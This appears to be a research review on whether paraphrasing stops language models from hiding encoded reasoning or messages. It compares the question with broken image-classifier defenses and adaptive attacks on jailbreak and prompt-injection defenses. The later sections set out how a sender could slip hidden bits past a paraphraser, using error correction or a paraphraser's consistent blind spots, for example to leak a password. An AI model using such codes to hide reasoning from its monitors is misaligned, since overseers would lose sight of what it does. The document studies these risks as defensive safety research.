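Accuracy stayed about the same for almost all the tasks and lengths, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that the particular phrasing was unlikely to explain why reasoning helped. However, reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on six of the eight tasks and lowered it on another. It raised accuracy by 15 points on the remaining task, algebra problems from the same collection that Roger and Greenblatt later used, so only that task could have shown a large loss from removing a useful code.

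In later tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic avoided interrupting the model by training copies of the base model on either original or paraphrased solutions. The two sets of copies scored similarly. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues described Anthropic as the only leading developer to have published evaluations meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

They also argue that each outcome of this test has two possible explanations. If the two copies score equally well, the original solutions may have contained no useful code, or a code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code that mattered, or it may have damaged the ordinary content, as the aggressive prompt did to the loan summaries.

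The training step adds further complications. The base model might fail to learn a real code from a limited number of examples, so the code would help neither copy. Paraphrases might also be harder to learn from because their style is unfamiliar. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet experiment had a similar problem. Randomly deleting 20% of the words from the solutions sharply lowered a smaller model's score, which could mean that the deletions broke a fragile code or only that models learn badly from mangled text. Deleting words from the paraphrases lowered the score by about the same amount, which favors the second explanation.

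An unchanged score is still informative if the paraphraser is known to do something. Suppose a code adds c points to the score and paraphrasing destroys a fraction b of its usefulness. The score should then fall by roughly b × c points. If it actually falls by d points, the code was worth about

c = d / b.

In a discussion of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet test, the experimenter guessed that the paraphrases had broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the later reasoning. If they broke exactly a fifth (b = 0.2), the small observed gap meant that a code could be worth at most about 7 points, while the reasoning as a whole was worth more than 50. On the same assumption, a 5-point gap in a future model would allow a code worth 25 points, and the experimenter said a gap of that size would be very concerning.

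The formula depends on b, and the loan experiment shows how much b can vary. With a prompt adapted from the one used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, paraphrasing removed one syntactic code entirely and had no measurable effect on either semantic code. If b is zero, the scores wouldn't change no matter how many points a code was worth. The formula also assumes that usefulness falls in proportion to damage. The experimenter acknowledged that a small amount of readable reasoning might provide most of the benefit, which would make a large hidden part look unimportant.

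For current models, the tests are good evidence against the worry that much of the benefit of reasoning comes from a fragile code in its wording. They are weaker evidence against a code in the meaning. Math leaves less room for such a code than loan summaries do because each step has to be correct, but even the choice of which approach to try first can be a signal. Schulz and colleagues found, as did Karpov, that models are poor at disguising a computation even when trained or instructed to do so, which is also reassuring. None of this rules out a code that a model uses only in rare situations.

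### When the paraphraser adds the hidden information

A paraphraser also chooses words, and its choices can leave traces of its own. The evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original demonstration by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

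Gisler and colleagues tested whether the same thing could happen through paraphrasing. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal and to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences on subjects such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. They then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked it about its favorite animal. The teacher and the student were both copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

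Students of a teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a teacher without that instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 or 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher then paraphrased sentences hostile to its favorite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, its students still chose that animal more often, by 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles.

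The supplied sentences fixed the meaning and the teacher chose only the wording, so the wording must have carried the preference, unless the paraphrases differed in meaning too subtly for the filters to detect. Gisler and colleagues can't fully rule that out. Their result doesn't show that a hidden message survives paraphrasing, because the paraphraser was the source of the trait. It does add a requirement for a trusted paraphraser, which is that it has no unwanted traits of its own to pass on. The usual worry is that a paraphraser might read a code and pass it on, but here the student acquired the teacher's preference even though the teacher had no code to read and followed its instructions to preserve the meaning. Inspecting the paraphrases wouldn't have revealed this. Gisler and colleagues suggest that testing the model that produced the data for unwanted traits may still work, and the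 same would apply to a paraphraser.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that traits already in the training data could survive even when a different model paraphrased every example. The effect varied widely, and in one case the student's rate of showing the trait fell from 78% to 24%. Mixed results would be expected if the teacher's outputs carried traces of the trait in both their content and their wording, since a paraphrase removes only the traces in the wording.

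A trait like this is also a much smaller message than those in the earlier tests. Picking one of five animals takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the student had 10,000 examples to learn it from. That is about 0.0002 bits per example, far less than a test on single answers would detect. A limit of a few bits per answer would be reassuring about encoded reasoning but would mean little for a training set, where very small traces can add up.

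They can add up because they all point the same way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the paraphrasing result with a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. A single steering vector, one direction in the model's internal activity, accounted for the transfer. So the student seems to learn a slight overall bias from the data without having to decode anything.

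It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. The strict paraphrasing experiment used one model as both teacher and student, and tested only preferences for animals. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), cited by Gisler and colleagues, found that transfer weakened when the student's task prompt was a paraphrase of the teacher's instead of an exact copy. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect is typically absent when developers update all of a model's weights, but can be strong under low-rank adaptation, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of adjustments. A developer who trains the whole model may therefore be at less risk from a biased paraphraser. But Feng and colleagues also found that more data strengthened the transfer, so a larger set of paraphrases from the same source could make the problem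 worse.

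## How were input transformations for images defeated?

Most of the paraphrasing tests described so far used a sender that had not been trained against the paraphraser. Defenses that transformed images before classifying them were tested in 2018 against attacks adapted to them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, show a photograph of a king penguin that a standard classifier labels a chihuahua after changes too small to see. Formally, the attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y and looks for a change δ such that

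F(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where F is the classifier and ε is the distortion limit. A common limit is 8/255, which means that no color value in any pixel may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

An ordinary input image has about 150,000 color values, so trial and error would take forever. Instead, the attacker uses the gradient. The classifier's loss L is a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong, and the gradient of L tells the attacker, for each color value, whether raising it a little would increase or decrease the loss. The standard attack repeats one step many times:

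x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))).

This moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. Proj then pulls back any value that has passed the distortion limit. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute this exactly, as long as every step between the picture and the loss has a useful slope.

### Cropping, quilting and random padding

The changes this search finds are finely tuned to particular pixels, so it was natural to hope that almost any disturbance would break them. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five disturbances on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

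- Cropping: they took 30 random crops of each image, enlarged them and averaged the classifier's answers.
- Bit-depth reduction: they cut each color value to 3 bits, or eight levels.
- JPEG compression.
- Total variance minimization: they kept a random half of the pixels and computed the simplest picture consistent with them.
- Image quilting: they rebuilt the picture from 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean photographs, using a database of a million patches, so that no pixel the attacker had touched reached the classifier.

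Without a defense, the attacks succeeded on nearly every image. Cropping restored accuracy to 40–60%, and variance minimization and quilting restored it to 30–40%. The expected maximum was 76%. Retraining the classifier on transformed images helped a great deal. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defense stopped 60% of strong attacks when the adversary had the classifier's weights and 90% when the adversary didn't.

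The attacker did not know about the transformation in any of these tests. Guo and colleagues had criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, and they gave two reasons to expect theirs to hold against an informed attacker. Quilting and variance minimization are hard to differentiate, so the attacker lacks a gradient to use. They are also random, so the attacker has to find one perturbation that works across a distribution of images. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed for their transformations to future work.

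Xie and colleagues' defense relied on randomness alone. It resized each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position on a black background 331 pixels across. This gave 12,528 possible patterns and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 3 percentage points. Against attackers who didn't know about the defense and refined their changes over many steps, accuracy was about 97% or more. The defense helped much less against cruder attacks that took a single large step, which could still cut an ordinary network's accuracy to about 50%. In one test, enlarging the image by a single pixel raised a classifier's accuracy from about 3% to 98% against one of the strongest attacks of the time. The full method, combined with another defense, came second out of 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

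Unlike Guo and colleagues, they also tested an informed attacker, who looked for perturbations that worked on 21 chosen patterns at once. This attack lowered Inception-v3's accuracy to 32.8% in the worst case. They called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible".

### Borrowing a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that defenses like these make it harder to find adversarial examples by following gradients, but don't remove the examples. They called this effect obfuscated gradients. A defense can cause it with a step that has no useful derivative, with randomness, or with a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

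Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose a picture has a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, and a classifier outputs "day" above 0.45 and "night" below it. The defender first rounds x to the nearest tenth, so 0.44 becomes 0.4, which is night, and 0.46 becomes 0.5, which is day. A change of 0.02 still flips the output. But the rounding function is flat at 0.44, so its slope there is zero, and by the chain rule so is the slope of everything computed from the rounded value. The standard attack multiplies its step by the sign of the slope, which is zero here, so it leaves x unchanged.

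The defense in this example achieves nothing, because rounding changes only the slope. Every brightness below 0.45 is still classified as night, and the rest are still classified as day.

To get around this, the attacker uses the real rounding step to compute the answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding left x unchanged, which gives that step a slope of 1. Suppose x starts at 0.44 and the attacker changes it in steps of 0.004, roughly one level of brightness on the usual scale. The gradient points toward "day", so x rises to 0.444, then 0.448, then 0.452. The first two values still round to 0.4, but the third rounds to 0.5, and the classifier outputs "day".

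Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation. If g is the transformation and f is the classifier, the attacker replaces the missing gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f at the transformed picture:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

In the backward calculation, the attacker can replace the transformation g with the identity function whenever g(x) ≈ x. The defender has to keep this roughly true, because a transformation that changed the picture much would ruin the classification. If g changes the picture more, the attacker can use another smooth function that resembles it. The gradient estimate is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack takes more steps, but the errors mostly cancel out. The forward calculation should still use the real g. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks worked far less well, or not at all, when they replaced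 g there too, because the attacks then targeted a different classifier from the one in use.

### Averaging over the randomness

For random defenses, the attacker goes after the average result. If t is a transformation that the defender draws at random from a set T, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)).

At each step, the attacker samples n transformations the way the defender would, computes a gradient for each, and changes the image in the direction of the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation.

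Suppose that brightening a certain pixel helps the attacker under 70% of the paddings and hurts by the same amount under the other 30%. An attacker who looks at one random padding moves that pixel the wrong way 30% of the time, but one who averages over 30 paddings does so less than 1% of the time. These error rates are the same whether there are 12,528 possible paddings or 12 billion, because the accuracy of the average depends on how many paddings the attacker samples, not on how many exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing these defenses, therefore warns designers that an exponentially large space of random choices may not make attacks exponentially harder.

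Xie and colleagues tried an informed attack that used the same 21 patterns throughout, and its perturbations overfitted to them. Drawing new patterns at every step avoids this.

### What remained of the nine defenses

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but did not prove it. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The techniques defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

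They first reproduced the results of Guo and colleagues, with accuracy above 60% for the strongest transformations under the smallest perturbations. They then took each transformation in turn. Averaging was enough against cropping, and a borrowed gradient was enough against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Variance minimization and quilting needed both. Accuracy under the same small perturbations fell to 0%, and the attacker could choose which wrong label the classifier gave. (In private correspondence, the designers of quilting suggested that it might do better if the attacker didn't know exactly how it worked.)

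With random resizing and padding, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to 0% when Athalye and colleagues used an attack that Xie and colleagues had called impossible. The attack succeeded on every image, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

The two defenses that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to correctly label adversarial examples generated throughout training. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, at a distortion limit of about 8/255. The new attacks couldn't reduce its accuracy below what its designers had reported. This result isn't directly comparable with the zeros above, because ImageNet is much harder and adversarial training was difficult to do at its scale.

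Combining a weak defense with adversarial training could even work worse than adversarial training alone. One of the seven defenses converted each color value into a string of ones and zeros, then trained the classifier on adversarial examples from its designers' own attack on that encoding. They reported 80% accuracy. The borrowed gradient cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself, because the attack used in training was too weak.

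### Better tests and more transformations

Researchers responded by testing new defenses against adaptive attacks before publishing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. The attacks reduced the accuracy of all 13 to well below the published figures, and in most cases to that of an undefended model.

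Breaking these defenses required no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defenses with attacks that had broken earlier ones, without adapting the attacks. The attacks that worked were simpler than those the designers had tried, but each had to be tailored to a particular defense, and no single attack would have broken them all. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

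Another response was to combine many transformations. A 2019 defense, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), applied a large random selection of them to each image in random order, including blurring, noise, color shifts and compression. Its designers reported that it was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defenses. In their tests, they attacked it with gradients borrowed from small neural networks, each trained to imitate one transformation.

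Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that the networks used to imitate its transformations did so poorly. For instance, each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network couldn't represent a crop that moves pixels across the picture. The attack using these imitations left BaRT at 52% accuracy. Treating every transformation as if it did nothing, the crudest approximation available, left it at 36%. Using the true gradient wherever one existed left it at 25%, so the attack using imitations, though technically adaptive, had overstated BaRT's accuracy under attack by a factor of two.

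Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this kind they could, choosing transformations with exact gradients and tuning their settings automatically. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defended model had 89% accuracy with no attack and 71% under the standard averaging attack. Their improved attack, which reduced the noise in the averaged gradient, lowered accuracy to 6%. They allowed changes of 16/255, twice the common limit. On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered accuracy only from 34% to 30%, so the defense may provide some real robustness there, though less than adversarial training does.

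### Why more randomness doesn't solve the problem

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five random defenses that others had broken by averaging over the random draws, but they did so without that averaging. Taking smaller steps, and for some defenses more of them, was usually enough. The attacks succeeded 99% of the time against Guo and colleagues' defense and 100% of the time against Xie and colleagues'. The attack on Xie and colleagues' defense used 200 gradient calculations per image, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. Each step uses a new random draw, so a long run of small steps has the effect of averaging over them. Most of these defenses didn't have enough randomness to stop even an attacker who ignored it.

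Gao and colleagues show that averaging starts to matter when a defense uses more randomness, but that the added randomness creates another problem for the defense. Heavy random changes make the classifier worse on ordinary pictures, so developers retrain it on transformed pictures until it gives the same answer whichever transformation they draw. If the retraining succeeds perfectly, then F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t, and the defended classifier gives the same answers as the undefended one.

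They prove a version of this for a toy problem. Each example is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defense adds noise centered on +1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker may shift any example by 0.5, their formulas give the following results.

| Classifier | Correct with no attack | Share of those that survive an attack | Correct under attack |
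|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which rises when the defender adds noise and falls again as the defender restores accuracy. The last column shows that at no stage does the defense classify more examples correctly under attack than the undefended classifier does. The defense seemed robust because the classifier was already getting examples wrong without an attack, mostly examples close to the decision boundary that an attacker would have flipped anyway. In experiments on real images, retraining BaRT on its own transformations brought clean accuracy above 90% and attack success close to 100%.

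Randomness also gives the attacker extra chances. Suppose a randomized classifier gets a certain attacked image right 99% of the time. An attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one mistake. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a deterministic version gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image gains nothing.

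### Purification with diffusion models

The most capable later versions of these defenses clean the input with a generative model that has learned what natural pictures look like. PixelDefend, an early version, was among the seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% by using a borrowed gradient.

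Newer versions use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known one, DiffPure. The defender adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove the noise, which should leave a clean version of the picture. This is closer to a real rewrite than JPEG compression is, because the model generates new fine detail.

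Diffusion purification is also harder to attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that calculating gradients as if the transformation did nothing works fairly well against filters and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean picture, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which change even clean pictures substantially. An attacker can instead calculate the true gradient through the whole purification process, but this takes a great deal of computation because, as *NADD* (2026) notes, the process can run to several hundred steps.

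For a while, then, high accuracy under attack could mean either that the defense was good or that the attacker didn't have enough memory to compute the full gradient. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have since found that AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers because it doesn't get a usable gradient. Recent evaluations fit the full gradient in memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and they average over the random noise.

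Lucas and colleagues tested how much of DiffPure's robustness came from its randomness. They made it deterministic by adding the same noise pattern every time, which lowered its accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and using three matched the original accuracy. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the cleaning. However, they used an attack from AutoAttack, so the 67% may be too high.

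Averaging over the purifier's random noise may not settle whether the defense works either. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the perturbations an attacker finds under different settings of that noise and measured an average correlation of only 0.08. An attack tuned to one noise pattern therefore has little in common with the attack that would work on another, and averaging over many patterns does only slightly better. The number of random draws can also matter a lot. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a different defense based on filtered transformations, reports that increasing the draws per attack step from 5 to 20 lowered its accuracy by about 19 percentage points at the larger distortion limits. At the largest limit, a third of that loss came between 10 and 20 draws, so an attacker using more than 20 might lower the accuracy further.

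The evidence on simpler transformations, which people still use, is clearer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested them on AI agents that shop online using screenshots of web pages, some of which contained adversarial images. With JPEG compression, the agent was right 40% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8% of the time against one who did. With added noise, the figures were 40% and 12%. The test used only 60 pages, but drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

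### Twelve defenses for language models

Some of the people who broke the image defenses have since turned to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack not tailored to the defense.

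Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested variations, and more than 500 people in an online competition. The automated attackers worked in a loop, proposing an attack, scoring the result and trying again. For each defense, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to succeed and gave them plenty of computing power. They reasoned that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

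| How the defense works | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| A secret check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

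The defenses did much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told how the defense worked and 95% with a full description.

On a subset of cases that both tried, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them. With images, by contrast, a few lines of code outperform any human. Text is made of discrete words, which can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixel values can, and Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defense works for text than for images. None of the 12 defenses used paraphrasing.

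### A defense with a proof

Randomized smoothing, one defense that also adds random noise, comes with a guarantee. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no attacker can change the outcome of this vote without altering the picture by at least a certain distance:

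R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

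Suppose σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "penguin" and 10% "chihuahua". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Any change shorter than 0.64 leaves the vote at "penguin", no matter what the attacker knows or how much computing power they have.

The proof works because the attacker can move the center of the cloud of noisy copies but can't control the noise. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and a classifier that labels individual copies can't treat the two clouds very differently. In the worst case, a move of length d lowers the winner's share from p_A to

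Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

With the numbers above, a move of 0.5 could reduce the penguin vote from 90% to 61%, and a move of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The guarantee doesn't depend on gradients, so it can't be the result of a defender accidentally hiding them. The defense doesn't need secrecy either. Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing resists attack about equally well when the defender reuses the same noise every time, as long as the vote includes at least about five copies.

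The guarantee covers only small changes, however. An ordinary ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3, or about 150,000, color values. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them allows each to change by 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step. An attacker working under the common limit of 8 steps per value can change the image by a distance of about 12, almost 20 times the guaranteed distance. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also criticizes certified distances as typically too small to cover even changes nobody would notice.

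More noise increases R if the vote stays the same, but the vote usually changes. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes a general tradeoff in defenses that add noise, where a larger σ makes the classifier harder to attack but less accurate. The proof also guarantees only that the label won't change, so if the vote for the original picture is wrong, the label stays wrong.

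The vote also requires more computation. Cohen and colleagues ran the classifier on 100 copies for an ordinary prediction. Certifying a distance takes many more, since the defender has to estimate p_A from a sample and allow for sampling error. If all 100 copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 93%, which certifies a distance of 1.5σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, the certified distance rises to 3.8σ, so a thousand times the computation increases the distance by a factor of about two and a half.

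## How far does the failure of image defenses carry over to paraphrasing?

Image defenses and paraphrasers have the same basic design. An image defense puts a transformation g in front of a classifier f. In much the same way, a paraphraser P sits between a sender's encoder E and a receiver's decoder D:

picture + perturbation → g → f → label

message → E → P → D → recovered message

Image defenses and paraphrasers both use a middle step that should keep what matters and destroy whatever an attacker added. Researchers first tested both against attackers who ignored this step, and both looked good. The image defenses then failed against attackers who took it into account. Whether paraphrasers will fail too depends on how much a hidden message has in common with an adversarial example.

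### A wrong answer and a shared code

An image attacker needs only one wrong decision from a classifier that is already oversensitive to tiny changes, whereas the sender of a hidden message needs a receiver who interprets it as intended. A receiver who doesn't know the code can't read the message, however cleverly the sender writes it.

Hidden messages are harder to set up than attacks on image classifiers because they need a receiver that can decode them. They are also harder to stop, because the receiver cooperates with the sender. If a paraphraser garbles a code in a predictable way, the receiver can learn the garbled version, whereas a classifier doesn't adapt to help its attacker.

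The sender also has more freedom than an image attacker, who has to push a particular picture across a boundary that the classifier's training has already fixed. A sender and receiver can build a code from any difference that survives paraphrasing. If a paraphraser erases nineteen out of twenty kinds of difference, they can still put the whole message in the one that remains.

### Limits on each side

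An image attacker must keep its changes to the original image within a distortion limit. A sender writes the whole answer itself, so it has no original text to stay close to, but the answer still has to do the task well and avoid looking suspicious.

These limits are looser than a distortion limit, because two good answers to an open-ended question may have hardly a sentence in common. But an image attacker can use the whole distortion limit without penalty, whereas a code hidden in text can lower the model's score. If a code raises the score by 2 points through better answers and lowers it by 3 through awkward wording, training will remove the code.

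The defender also has limits, and they are tighter for paraphrasing than for image transformations. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits from each picture, so a transformation can in principle discard nearly everything else. A paraphraser has to keep whatever a reader might need, including any choices of meaning that carry hidden information.

### Noise slows a message down

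Randomized image defenses failed because an attacker could average over the random draws. A sender and receiver can do something similar with error correction, which spreads each bit of the message over many choices.

Suppose a model signals one bit whenever it chooses between two equivalent phrasings, and the paraphraser flips that choice with probability p = 0.4. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel. Its capacity is

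C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(0.4) is about 0.971, so the capacity is about 0.029 bits per use. The paraphraser has removed 97% of the information, but 1,000 independent uses can still carry about 29 bits, almost enough for a six-character password drawn from 32 symbols. (This is a ceiling that senders approach only over very long messages. With exactly 1,000 uses and a 1% risk of failure, the best code would manage roughly half as much.)

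The simplest code repeats one bit 101 times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. About 61 copies arrive intact on average, and the vote is right about 98% of the time.

The capacity is zero only at p = 0.5, where the new phrasing is independent of the old one. A paraphraser close to this point is still a good defense, since at p = 0.49 a thousand uses carry only 0.3 bits. Flipping choices more than half the time helps the sender. At p = 0.9 the capacity rises to 0.53 bits per use, because the receiver can reverse every choice it reads.

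At 0.029 bits per choice, the channel would be nearly useless for encoded reasoning, which needs each intermediate result within a few sentences. An attacker could still use it to leak a password over thousands of answers.

The figure of 29 bits also assumes that the paraphraser treats each choice independently, which real paraphrasers may not do. A paraphraser can have an error rate of 0.4 by leaving a fifth of the choices alone and replacing the rest with coin tosses, half of which are right by chance. If it picks a new fifth at random each time and the receiver can't tell which, the limit is 29 bits. But if it always leaves the same fifth alone, such as the order of items in a list, a sender who knows this can hide the message in only those choices and send 200 bits per 1,000 choices, even though the average error rate is still 0.4.

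Errors can also affect a whole text at once. If the paraphraser flips either every choice in a text or none of them, the sender can start with a bit that both sides know in advance. The receiver checks whether that bit has flipped and then reads the other 999 correctly. If the paraphraser imposes one house style on some texts and leaves others alone, it erases every copy of a bit repeated within an affected text, so the sender has to spread the message over several texts. The average error rate for individual choices is therefore a poor guide to how much an informed sender could get through.

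### A channel that nobody learns to use

Even if a channel has capacity, a sender and receiver may never find a code that uses it. When Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 2,000 worked examples of the election-year code, the model failed to learn to use it accurately in two of six runs, although the channel had the same capacity in all six.

Nobody would supply worked examples of a code in ordinary training, so a model would have to discover one through reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning would take the place of the gradients used in image attacks. It avoids two obstacles that defeated early image attacks, because it doesn't need to differentiate the paraphraser and its scores already average over random rewrites. But an image attacker learns from a single calculation which way to move each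 of 150,000 color values, while a model in training may get only one score per attempt, and only for things it has already tried. Roger and Greenblatt write that models might learn steganography if they can "explore their way into it".

A toy example shows why this is hard. A model has to pass on a yes or a no through its choice between two openings, A and B. It picks A with probability 1/2 + s for yes and 1/2 − s for no. When it reads the text back, it interprets A as yes with probability 1/2 + r and B as yes with probability 1/2 − r. Its chance of getting the right answer is

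1/2 + 2sr.

If s and r are both zero, changing only one gains nothing, so training doesn't reward either half of the code without the other. If both happen to be 0.05, the code gains half a percentage point, and it would take about 40,000 attempts to distinguish that from luck. A paraphraser that flips the opening with probability p multiplies the gain by 1 − 2p. With p = 0.4, the gain falls to a tenth of a percentage point and the number of attempts rises to about a million. The paraphraser makes the code much harder to find but doesn't remove the reward for finding it.

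An image attacker doesn't have this problem, because the classifier already responds strongly to small changes. A language model may also have a head start if it has associations that affect both its writing and its reading, such as a cheerful tone for good news. This fits the loan experiments that Anwar and colleagues discuss, where a model found a code based on tone long before it found a private one.

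Some ordinary training practices could lead models to use hidden codes. Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for drifting too far from how it wrote before. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* points out that this discourages a strange dialect but may make steganography more likely, since the penalty doesn't apply when normal wording takes on a different meaning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models penalized for certain reasoning learned to encode it, and that the encoding generalized to new cases.

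When a test finds no hidden message, either the paraphraser blocks hidden messages or the model hasn't yet learned a code that gets through. Only the first explanation would still hold after a longer training run.

### What watermarking adds

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a copyright owner adds to a picture so that a detector can recognize it later. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, showed that removing a watermark and fooling a classifier are the same optimization problem. In both cases, the attacker looks for the smallest change t that produces the desired output:

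minimize d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y,

where d(t) is the size of the change and y is either a wrong label or "no watermark".

Someone attacking an image watermark alters the picture to destroy hidden information that the owner wants to preserve. With paraphrasing, the defender is the one who alters the text to destroy a hidden message. If attackers usually defeat image watermarks, that suggests the paraphraser should win.

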